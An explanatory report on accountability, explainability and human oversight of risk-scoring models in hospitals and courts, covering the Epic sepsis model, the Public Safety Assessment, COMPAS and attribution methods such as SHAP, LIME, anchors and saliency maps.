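# Explainability and human oversight in high-stakes AI decisions in health care and criminal justice

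## What accountability asks of AI decisions in hospitals and courts

Hospitals, insurers, courts and police forces use statistical and artificial intelligence (AI) models to help decide whom to treat, what to pay for, whom to detain and whom to arrest. Debate about these models focuses on two safeguards, explainability and human oversight. Explainability means that someone can say why a model produced a particular output. Human oversight means that a person checks the output and has the power to depart from it. Either safeguard can exist without the other, although people often ask for both as if one implied the other. For example, a doctor can overrule a score that nobody can explain, and a defendant can receive a perfect explanation of a score but have no one who will reconsider it.

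### Two systems in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health record software, supplies hospitals with a model to detect it. Every 15 minutes the model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and procedures. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025.

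In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated an updated sepsis prediction model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. For each system, they used the score threshold that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. Between 13 and 26 percent of the visits above that threshold involved sepsis, so most of the flagged patients did not have it. The threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 30 would have counted as a warning at Michigan but not at Emory. Dutta and colleagues also point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance of sepsis.

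The courtroom example is easier to examine. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides the terms on which the person may go home to await trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives the judge three predictions: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 past cases. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that supports the tool's users, reports in *About the Public Safety Assessment* that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide.

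The PSA has nine inputs, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for each.

| Input | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
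| Prior felony conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Missed court date in past two years | 2 (4 if two or more) | 1 (2 if two or more) | – |
| Missed court date before that | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

*One point in total for a prior conviction of either kind.

The points then become scores. For failure to appear, totals of 0, 1 and 2 give scores of 1, 2 and 3; a total of 3 or 4 gives 4, a total of 5 or 6 gives 5, and 7 gives 6. For a new arrest, 0 points give a score of 1, and the score rises by one with every two points, up to the top score of 6 at 9 or more points. The third total produces only a yes-or-no "violence flag", which appears at 4 points out of 7.

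In an invented example, police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed one court date last year. His failure-to-appear points total 4 (1 + 1 + 2), which converts to a score of 4. His new-arrest points total 7 (2 + 3 + 1 + 1), which converts to a score of 5. He has 2 points toward the violence flag, too few to trigger it.

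Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* stresses that the PSA on its own recommends neither release nor detention. Local officials write a second formula, the matrix, which turns scores into suggested conditions of release. Arizona's version, set out in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015), placed anyone with a violence flag, an extradition or one of a list of grave charges in the strictest category, "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended." For everyone else, it added the two scores. A sum of 2 to 5 meant release on a promise to return; sums of 6, 7 and 8 meant progressively stricter conditions; and 9 or more generally meant maximum conditions. Certain other charges, such as stalking or arson, raised the result by one level.

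The shoplifter's scores of 4 and 5 add up to 9, which puts him in the strictest category. But in California, the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts the same scores at Level 2 of 3. It also reports that 73 percent of people with these scores are likely to appear in court and 55 percent are likely to stay free of arrest. The prediction is the same in both places, so the difference comes entirely from policy. Policy also determines the effect of the violence flag, which the City of New Orleans has used to raise a defendant's risk level by one step.

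Dane County, Wisconsin, uses a formula that recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. In a randomized trial there, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024) found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

### From an account to a remedy

Accountability requires three steps: someone accounts for a decision to a body with the power to judge it, that body judges it, and a consequence or remedy follows. For example, a court releases the defendant, a hospital compensates the patient, or an agency withdraws the tool. If the process stops early, no one has been held accountable, even if much information has been shared.

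An explanation of a model's output is only part of the account. In the shoplifter's case the explanation is complete because the whole calculation fits in a table, which shows that three of his seven new-arrest points come from the pending charge. A full account would also include whether that charge was really pending, why Arizona placed a sum of 9 in its strictest category, and what weight the judge gave the recommendation. Accountability also requires a court willing to hear the complaint.

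Suppose a prosecutor had dropped the pending charge a week earlier and the database had not been updated. Correcting the record would lower the defendant's failure-to-appear points from 4 to 3, which leaves that score at 4. His new-arrest points would fall from 7 to 4, lowering that score from 5 to 3. The Arizona sum of the two scores would then be 7, which falls in the middle of the three levels of conditions. His lawyer can work this out by hand because Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) requires every report to show the person's result on all nine factors, although it forbids court staff to score by hand, to avoid errors. The explanation is therefore valuable to the defendant, provided that a judge will listen.

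### Complexity and secrecy

Other models are hard to check in this way, for reasons that call for different remedies. Some are opaque because they are complex. A deep neural network that reads scans passes the brightness of each pixel through many layers of arithmetic, with millions of weights learned in training. Even if its maker published every weight, a radiologist would not understand the model any better. This complexity has created demand for post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. One such method, SHAP, divides the credit for an output among the inputs.

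American courts, prisons and probation services use COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment that is opaque mainly because its maker keeps it that way. Northpointe, now called Equivant, first developed it in 1998. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that a score from 1 to 10 ranks a person against a comparison group of other offenders, with 8 to 10 counting as high. Each agency chooses its comparison group, so the same answers can produce different scores in different places.

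Behind the ranking lies a raw score, which Northpointe calculates from 137 questionnaire items. The items feed subscales, such as history of violence, and a formula combines the subscales with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the published form for violent reoffending, which amounts to:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

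Northpointe does not publish the weights, the w's. Nor does its documentation show how the answers combine into subscales.

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the COMPAS formula from public records in Broward County, Florida. They reasoned that a person with no criminal history before the current arrest should have the lowest raw score possible at that age. If the published formula were right, those minimum scores would fall in a straight line as age rises. Instead, the decline slows with age. The general score drops by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from there to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. They conclude that COMPAS is probably a sum of separate terms in which the age term is curved, but they call this a conjecture because only the designers can check it. Their data included no items on work, education or drug use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and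 Machine*, describe COMPAS as close to an ordinary linear additive model. The disagreement is over whether the age term in a short formula is curved, and Equivant could settle it quickly.

Leaving this unsettled hurt Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose COMPAS form contained a mistake that he noticed only after he was denied parole. Rudin and colleagues recount that he could prove the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score, so the denial stood. Like the shoplifter's lawyer, he needed the formula as well as the wrong input, but he had only the input.

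Such mistakes are more likely on longer forms. If each entry independently had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about three in four forms with 137 items would contain at least one error, compared with about one in twelve forms with nine items. Errors can still occur when a system is open, though. Rudin and colleagues also cite a very simple scoring system in California in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history. The court released him, and he killed a bystander before his trial.

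COMPAS is more typical of criminal justice risk tools than its reputation suggests. Most are older statistical scales, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who found only one real deployment of advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. They suggest this is because risk tools use a handful of facts, such as age and past offenses, while machine learning improves most on simpler methods when the data are images, sound or text. In medicine, the data often are images and text, and simple, readable models are hard to build for these, as Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) observe in *Justifiability and AI*.

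So criminal justice and health care need different remedies. Most criminal justice scores would need little beyond disclosure, which a court or legislature could order. Disclosing a scan-reading network would barely help its users understand it. They would still have to find a simpler model that performs as well, accept a post-hoc explanation, or rely on evidence that the system gives good results.

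The division is not strict, because some medical models are secret too. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum, and Epic kept it proprietary. The second version is both proprietary and complex. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Epic's customers can read how it developed the model, but patients are not among those customers.

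### What a person may want from an explanation

A person who asks "Why did this happen to me?" may want several things, including an explanation or a justification. Explaining the shoplifter's score means saying what produced it, chiefly the pending charge, while justifying it means showing that those reasons are good ones. The pending charge adds more to his new-arrest score than any other single input, even though the law presumes him innocent of it. Someone could fully understand the arithmetic and still think it wrong to give the charge that much weight.

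Babic and colleagues describe the contrast in terms from the philosophy of action, as one between motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which would make the act right. They compare assessing normative reasons to the work of an appeals court, which checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and the law was correctly applied, rather than searching for the judge's true motives. The analogy is a good one, but it also shows why stated reasons matter. An appeals court can review a decision because the trial left a record, and a score with no stated reasons gives a reviewer much less to work with.

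Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision next time. If the shoplifter keeps his court dates, last year's absence will eventually pass the two-year mark. It will then add one point to his failure-to-appear score instead of two, and none to his new-arrest score. Knowing this can help him only if he is arrested again.

To contest a decision is to challenge it as wrong and ask for its reversal. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish this from seeking recourse, where a person accepts the decision as sound and expects the institution to cooperate. Someone who contests a decision assumes that it is mistaken and that the institution may prefer to hide the error. Advice about recourse has to concern things a person can change, but a challenge may rest on race or sex, which he cannot change, or on a clerk's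 mistake. Huang and Grote ask only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review, not evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. This seems right for people who cannot inspect the model. Had Rodríguez faced that lower standard, proof of a wrong entry might have been enough to get the score recalculated.

Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that the machine decides alone. In a bail hearing or on a hospital ward, a judge or doctor makes the decision, so anyone who objects may have to challenge both the machine's score and how the judge or doctor interpreted it.

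### The powers to intervene, contest and amend

Human oversight includes intervention by a reviewer before a decision takes effect and contestation afterward by the affected person, or by a lawyer or relative acting for them. The reviewer might be a nurse who examines a flagged patient and finds no infection, or a judge who sets aside the matrix. European data protection law lists a right to human intervention alongside a right to contest the decision.

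Whoever controls the faulty part of a decision has the power to correct it, and that control is often split among several parties. A court clerk can correct a criminal record, a judge can reopen a bail order, and a county can revise its matrix. Changing the PSA's points is up to the people who maintain the tool. At Mass General Brigham, the Boston health system where Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis model, Epic set the model's structure and inputs, and the hospitals trained it on about 250,000 of their own patient visits. Such hospitals can retrain the model or move the alert threshold, but Epic has to remove a badly chosen input. Each repair can also happen without the others. Correcting Rodríguez's form would not by itself have reopened his parole decision, and reopening the decision would not have made the next prisoner's form less prone to error.

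The value of each power depends on how much time there is to use it. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, correct warnings came a median of 2 to 10 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A patient whom the model misses needs someone to intervene that day, and a successful complaint months later will not undo the harm. A defendant in jail, by contrast, can still gain a great deal from a hearing next week.

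It is still unclear how much explanations produced after the fact contribute to accountability. They might help a doctor or judge see when to distrust a score, or give a defendant the evidence to force a review. They might also help none of these people, in which case accountability would depend on whether people can intervene in, contest and amend decisions without explanations.

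## Feature attribution and what it can show

When a sepsis model puts a patient's risk at 45 percent, her doctor may want to know which readings pushed it up. Feature attribution methods assign each input a share of the prediction. SHAP is the best known, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, notes that people often consider it the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. Software usually shows the result as a row of bars that lead, input by input, from the average risk to the patient's own.

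### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP takes the difference between a model's output for a patient and its average output, and divides that difference among the model's inputs. It uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

SHAP has to estimate what the model would output with some inputs missing, because most models cannot run without all their inputs. It keeps the patient's own values for the inputs treated as known, fills in the rest with values from a background group of other patients, and averages the model's outputs. This average is the value function, v(S), where S is the set of known inputs. It equals the background group's average predicted risk when no inputs are known and the patient's own predicted risk when all of them are.

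A hypothetical model predicts risk from two inputs, age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The average risk is 10 percent. It is 20 percent given one patient's lactate, 15 percent given her age, and 45 percent given both. If SHAP reveals lactate first, lactate adds 10 points and age then adds 25. If it reveals age first, age adds 5 points and lactate then adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives lactate 20 points and age 15.

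With more inputs there are more orders, but the principle is the same. For a model with d inputs, the share of input j is:

share of j = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The second bracket is what j adds once those inputs are known. With two inputs, the first bracket is one half for each S.

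The shares always add up to the gap between this output and the average. In any single order, the steps lead from the average to the patient's own risk, so they total 35 points here, and averaging over orders does not change the total:

45 (output) = 10 (average) + 20 (lactate) + 15 (age)

SHAP measures each contribution against the average for a background group, so a feature's share depends on who is in that group. The shoplifter's pending charge added 3 points to his new-arrest total. If 40 percent of the background group also had a pending charge, the average contribution would be 1.2 points and his charge's share would be 1.8. If the group came from a county where 80 percent had one, the share would fall to 0.6, although the charge would still add 3 points to his total. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns of the medical version of this problem, in which the "average" patient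 in the data may not resemble a typical case.

### Different models, same shares

Suppose a second hospital uses a different model, which also gives this patient a risk of 45 percent.

| Inputs known | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Lactate only | 20% | 30% |
| Age only | 15% | 25% |
| Both | 45% | 45% |
| **SHAP share of lactate** | 20 points | 20 points |
| **SHAP share of age** | 15 points | 15 points |

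The two models give the same shares but behave differently. The second adds the two effects together. In the first, each input matters little without the other, and most of the risk comes from the combination. A doctor who sees "lactate: 20 points" might conclude that the risk would be about 25 percent without this lactate reading. If "without" means replacing her reading with other patients' readings, that is correct for the second model, but in the first the risk would drop to 15 percent. The average risk for other patients with her lactate is 20 percent in the first model and 30 percent in the second.

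Any model with an average risk of 10 percent and a final risk of 45 percent produces these same shares if its estimate is five percentage points higher when only lactate is known than when only age is known. The loss of detail grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 30 inputs has about a billion values of v(S), one for each possible set of known inputs, and SHAP condenses them into 30 numbers.

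### Causes, treatments and errors

An input can have a large share in a prediction without causing the illness, because the share describes only the model's arithmetic. High lactate, for example, is mostly a sign of a problem elsewhere in the body. The fact that someone ordered a lactate test might have an equally large share, since doctors order the test for patients they are worried about.

A large SHAP share also doesn't mean that changing the input would help. A drug that lowered lactate without treating the infection would lower the model's output, but the patient would be just as ill. Even the change in output is hard to predict from a share, as the two sepsis models show. Glenn Rodríguez could not have learned from a SHAP share whether the mistake on his COMPAS form had changed his score; he needed someone to run the model again with the right answer.

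The shares also add up when the output is wrong. If a laboratory had swapped two blood samples, lactate would still receive its 20 points. But the explanation could be useful then, because a doctor surprised by the warning would know to repeat the lactate test. SHAP can point people to inputs worth checking without giving a full picture of the model.

### When shares carry information

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study mathematically how much SHAP shares reveal about a model. Suppose a doctor knows only that a model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in a "leaf" holding the output. She learns that the tree gives her patient 45 percent, which rules out every tree that gives a different number. The SHAP shares, which she sees next, may rule out more trees.

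To test whether the shares have helped, draw some further patients at random and list every combination of outputs that the remaining trees could give them. In the paper's notation, F_predict is the set of models that agree with the patient's output, and F_explain is the smaller set that also agree with her explanation. The explanation is informative if:

Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

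Here S is the random sample of further patients, and the symbol ⊊ means that the left-hand list of possible outputs is shorter than the right-hand one. So an informative explanation has some chance of ruling out at least one combination of outputs that was possible before. Günther and colleagues treat this weak requirement as necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient.

If a model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, a patient's SHAP shares don't let her doctor rule out any outputs for a random sample of other patients, even when the shares are exact. The value function mixes the patient's own values with other people's, so her shares depend only on the overall average and on the model's outputs for real or made-up patients who match her exactly on at least one input. When the inputs are continuous measurements, a randomly drawn patient almost never matches her exactly on any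 of them. A tree of unlimited depth can put each drawn patient in a leaf so small that it contains nobody who matches the original patient on any input. The tree can then give any outputs in those leaves and still produce the same average and the same shares.

Limiting the tree's depth removes this freedom. A tree with at most K questions on any path has at most 2^K leaves, or eight when K is three. Once the drawn patients occupy all the leaves, none remain for adjusting the shares. Some combinations of outputs would then necessarily produce different shares from the ones the doctor received, so she can rule out those combinations.

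The negative result also holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting the shares of a thousand patients does not help. It holds even for additive models, in which each input contributes separately, if those contributions can be trees of any depth. SHAP recovers the contributions of an additive model exactly, but only at this patient's values, and the contribution of a slightly higher lactate could be completely different. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several other methods, including explanations from a model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs.

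It is debatable how much this should worry a hospital. Every tree in use has a finite depth, so the impossibility result never strictly applies to one. But the positive result may not apply in practice either, because its proof requires a sample at least about as large as the number of leaves, which means about a billion patients for a tree of depth 30. Models that combine many small trees, as Epic's does, can also be very deep when written out as a single tree. For example, 100 trees of depth 3 could become one tree 300 questions deep.

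A better objection is that the definition covers only what can be concluded with certainty. A doctor may think it far-fetched that a hospital's model would isolate individual patients in tiny leaves, and if she is right, she can learn something about similar patients from the shares. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of probable inference to future research, and they accept that attributions are a useful rule of thumb for exploring data or finding bugs. The theorem matters when a decision is in dispute, because someone who relies on the shares must then also show, with evidence other than the shares themselves, that the model is simple or stable enough for them to mean anything.

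### Disagreement between runs and between methods

The theorem assumes exact shares, but software often has to approximate them. Each share in a 30-input model involves over 500 million comparisons, so general-purpose versions of SHAP use a random sample of them. They also fill in missing inputs from a limited number of background records. A second run can therefore give different shares for the same patient and model.

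Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations of the same case differ from run to run. They explained each case five times, drawing 100 background records for each run, and compared the three top-ranked inputs. For one type of neural network, the differences exceeded a reference level derived from randomly perturbed rankings in 24 to 49 percent of comparisons, depending on the data set. On a large set of loan records, the most important input differed in 42.9 percent of the pairs of runs.

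Rankings were more stable on a small diabetes data set and another set of credit records, where the top input stayed the same in about 96 to 97 percent of runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that rankings are fragile when several inputs have nearly equal shares, since a small change in any of them can reorder the list. This can happen even when a prediction is confident, because its shares can also be close together.

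Replacing the random background records with a few typical ones, chosen by a clustering algorithm, makes the runs agree much better with one another. On the loan records, however, between 78 and 90 percent of the comparisons with a full-background calculation exceeded the reference level for the top three. The typical records represent a different population, so SHAP consistently estimates a slightly different quantity.

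Routine data preparation also affects explanations. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model to predict income from census data, then grouped people's ages into three, five or ten bands before passing them to the unchanged model. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of the 120 people tested. Yet between 45 and 94 percent kept their predicted class while the SHAP share for age changed by more than nearly all the differences between reruns. Part of this change is legitimate, because the model received a different age. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Hwang and colleagues. Patel used the same random draws before and after the grouping, which excluded the sampling noise that Hwang and colleagues had set out to measure.

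Other methods can disagree with SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the typical correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement. It also points out that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across Patel's repeated runs.

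SHAP still scores well in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026). It gets 5 out of 5 for including every input that influences the output and leaving out those that do not, and 4 out of 5 for stability. LIME gets 2 and 1. These scores are the researchers' judgments, made by reading the literature and revising first estimates from ChatGPT. They only rank the methods against each other, and the top scores apply only to exact SHAP values. They are compatible with the measurements by Hwang and colleagues, since even the best method of its kind can give a different main reason on a second run.

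Because of this instability, an institution that runs SHAP once may give a patient or defendant a reason that would have changed on a second run. An institution that wants to look good could run it several times and report the most favorable result. Patel cites earlier work showing that a dishonest developer can also hide a biased model behind innocent-looking SHAP and LIME explanations, by exploiting the unrealistic made-up cases on which both methods test the model. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of results over many runs. This would expose the instability, but a doctor would still have to work out what the shares mean.

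### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives whoever supplies an explanation the job of stating which conclusions are safe to draw from it and which are not. This information goes on an explanation card that accompanies the SHAP output.

Their medical example is a doctor who uses a model for chronic heart disease. Her patient is 43, and his age has a SHAP share of −0.22, on a scale where scores above zero count as sick. She may well assume that similar patients of a similar age have a similar share. If she looks at a plot of many patients' shares against their ages, she will see that a 53-year-old's share is about zero. She may then conclude that her patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older, and that predicted risk rises with age in general.

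All of these conclusions can be false. In one model that Günther and colleagues trained, a patient's nearest neighbors included people of almost the same age whose shares for age had opposite signs. In another, the shares rose steadily with age, but when the researchers changed one patient's age and held everything else fixed, his predicted risk fell. The shares of other inputs can also change with age, which a plot of the age shares does not show. The researchers suggest exercise-induced angina, a chest pain, as a possible cause, because a model might treat it as dangerous only at certain ages. An additive model does not have this problem, so the plot shows exactly how its prediction changes with age.

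To make a card, the provider finds the 50 patients most similar to this one and describes the range they cover. One sample card covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, and gives limits for cholesterol, heart rate and other readings. For each input, the provider plots the 50 patients' shares and draws a line through them. The provider then changes that input for each of the 50 patients, reruns the model, and plots the largest and smallest effects as two dotted lines. If the dotted lines stay close together, the provider states on the card that the shares "roughly reflect how age affects the prediction." If they are far apart, the doctor can see that she should not use the plot in this way.

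This extra information can make SHAP informative in the sense of the theorem. Suppose that in the first sepsis model, the lactate share stays within 3 points of 20 and the age share within 2 points of 15 for every patient in a certain range. Everyone in that range must then have a predicted risk between 40 and 50 percent, because the output is the average plus the shares. The doctor has learned something about other patients, and anyone with access to the model can check whether it is true. This makes providers more accountable, because others can find out if their claims are false.

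The sample card offers less than this guarantee, because its dotted lines come from 50 patients and a new patient within the same range could fall outside them. The range is wide enough to include many middle-aged men. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards prevent doctors from misreading SHAP, and they acknowledge that the SHAP card is rather technical. The dotted lines are arguably its most useful part, and they come from changing an input and rerunning the model, which requires access to the model but not SHAP.

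### Heatmaps on medical images

Explanation cards are designed for tables of inputs such as age and blood pressure. When a network reads scans, a radiologist would learn little from a list of how much each of a hundred thousand pixels contributed to the output. Developers therefore display attributions as a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the scan that highlights the areas that supposedly mattered most.

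Grad-CAM is a common way to make a heatmap. A late layer of an image-reading network produces a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to certain patterns in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much a small change in it would change the score for a diagnosis. It then adds the weighted grids together and keeps the positive values, which become the bright areas of the heatmap.

A heatmap may highlight a tumor even if the network has not learned to recognize tumors. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods for producing such maps in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still produced practically the same maps. The second test trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some of the maps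 still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Several maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. Plain Grad-CAM passed both tests.

Later work found limits to these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that maps of random noise score well because they also change when the model's weights do. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence for a method, though failing one still counts against it on that task.

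Researchers now concentrate on faithfulness, meaning how well the heatmap matches what the network used. A typical test blanks out parts of the image, starting with the areas brightest on the map, and records how quickly the network's confidence in its answer falls. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to networks that classify brain tumors on MRI scans. With a special training method, the brightest point lay on the tumor in 36 percent of heatmaps, up from 27 percent. Of three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. So the maps looked more convincing to a radiologist, but they did not clearly become better at showing what the network used.

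Both networks in that study classified over 94 percent of the pituitary tumors correctly, yet fewer than 13 percent of the heatmaps for those scans peaked on the tumor. The maps may be wrong, or they may be right and the networks rely on something else in the scan. The second explanation is plausible because earlier research had shown that tumor type in this data set can be predicted from clues outside the tumor. A radiologist cannot tell from the heatmap which problem is present, and the two need different fixes.

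Faithfulness tests are also imperfect, because their results can depend on how they hide parts of an image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven saliency methods on a breast MRI model. When they covered parts of the scan with black patches, even the best methods scored about the same as a random map, probably because black patches don't appear in real scans and disrupted the model's predictions. When they made the model ignore those parts instead, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout did far better than random. These two leading methods had similar overall scores but produced noticeably different maps on scans without a lesion. The model was only 57 percent accurate across three categories, so the ranking may not hold for better models.

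## Surrogate models, counterfactuals and models simple enough to read

SHAP explains a complex model by dividing credit among its inputs. An institution can instead fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the complex one, or state what change to a case would have changed the result. It can also use a simple model from the start, which needs no explanation afterward.

### How LIME fits a surrogate to one case

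LIME imitates a model in the neighborhood of one person. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with the example of a model that diagnoses flu in a patient who has a headache and is sneezing but is not tired. The procedure has five steps:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the patient's record, each with a random selection of its facts removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and note the output.
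3. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the real record.
4. Fit a linear formula with only a few inputs to the model's outputs, so that the closest copies count most.
5. Report the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

For the flu patient, sneezing and headache get positive coefficients, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one. The weight of a copy z of the record x is:

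weight of z = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

D is the distance between the two records, and σ sets the size of the neighborhood. A copy at distance σ counts 37 percent as much as an exact copy, and one at twice that distance counts 2 percent as much.

LIME can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME's coefficients showed that the model relied on words like "Posting," which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. A developer who sees this can tell that the accuracy figure is misleading and knows what to fix.

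### A straight line on a curved boundary

The coefficients hold only near the person they were fitted to. Fever and abnormally low temperature can both be signs of sepsis, so suppose that a hospital's model raises an alert when:

heart rate > 130 − 10 × (temperature − 37)²

On a graph, the boundary between alert and no alert is an arch. The heart-rate limit is 130 beats a minute at 37°C and falls to 90 at both 35°C and 39°C. Anna's temperature is 39°C and Ben's is 35°C. Both have a heart rate of 92, so both trigger an alert.

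Close to Anna, the arch looks like a straight line that drops 40 beats for every degree. LIME would therefore produce roughly this surrogate for her:

heart rate > 90 − 40 × (temperature − 39)

Anna's doctor can correctly conclude that a higher temperature would make an alert more likely, but warming Ben toward 37 degrees would end his alert. Applied to Ben, Anna's formula would set his limit at 250 beats a minute and so wrongly predict no alert. Babic and colleagues make the same geometric point about LIME, that a straight line touching a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere.

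The explanation also depends on the size of the neighborhood. If σ were so large that copies spread evenly from 35 to 39 degrees all counted about the same, the two slopes would cancel out and temperature would get a coefficient near zero, even though it helped trigger both alerts. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a model curves sharply, and they suggest telling users how well the formula fits the altered copies.

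### Surrogates for a whole model

A global surrogate imitates a model across all cases. The developer takes a large set of past cases, replaces the real outcomes with the model's outputs, and trains a small decision tree or linear formula to predict those outputs. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it agrees with the model.

A surrogate can closely match a model's outputs while using different inputs. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that the formula showed only what ProPublica's surrogate depended on. COMPAS scores seem to depend nonlinearly on age. If a surrogate assumes a linear relationship, some of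 the error can appear as an effect of race, because Black defendants in American data are younger on average. COMPAS may still be biased, but a surrogate cannot settle the question. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, similarly objects that anyone who disputes the output of LIME or SHAP is disputing an approximation rather than the model.

### Anchors

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) tried to address a weakness of LIME, their earlier method: users cannot tell which other cases a LIME explanation applies to. An anchor is an if-then rule that is almost enough by itself to determine the model's output. For Anna, "temperature at least 39 and heart rate above 90" is a perfect anchor, since every such patient triggers an alert. The rule clearly doesn't apply to Ben.

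The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. To test each candidate condition, the program makes up cases that satisfy the rule with that condition added. It then estimates the rule's precision, which is the share of these cases for which the model gives the same output as for the real case. The program keeps the best candidate and stops once precision has reached a target, such as 95 percent, with enough statistical confidence. Among the rules that qualify, it favors those with high coverage, meaning they apply to many cases.

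*A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) gives a medical example in which the anchor for a predicted death had a single condition, apparently a code for how far a cancer had spread. The anchor had a precision of 96 percent and a coverage of 22 percent. Ribeiro and colleagues used anchors to explain a model that predicted rearrest after prison. One anchor for a prediction of rearrest was that the person was male, Black and unmarried, had one to five prior offenses, and had committed a crime that was not against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

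An anchor gives no information about people its rule doesn't cover. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research center for data science and AI, also warns that the method has to divide continuous measurements into bands with arbitrary thresholds and may find no suitable rule for a complex model.

### How to compute a counterfactual

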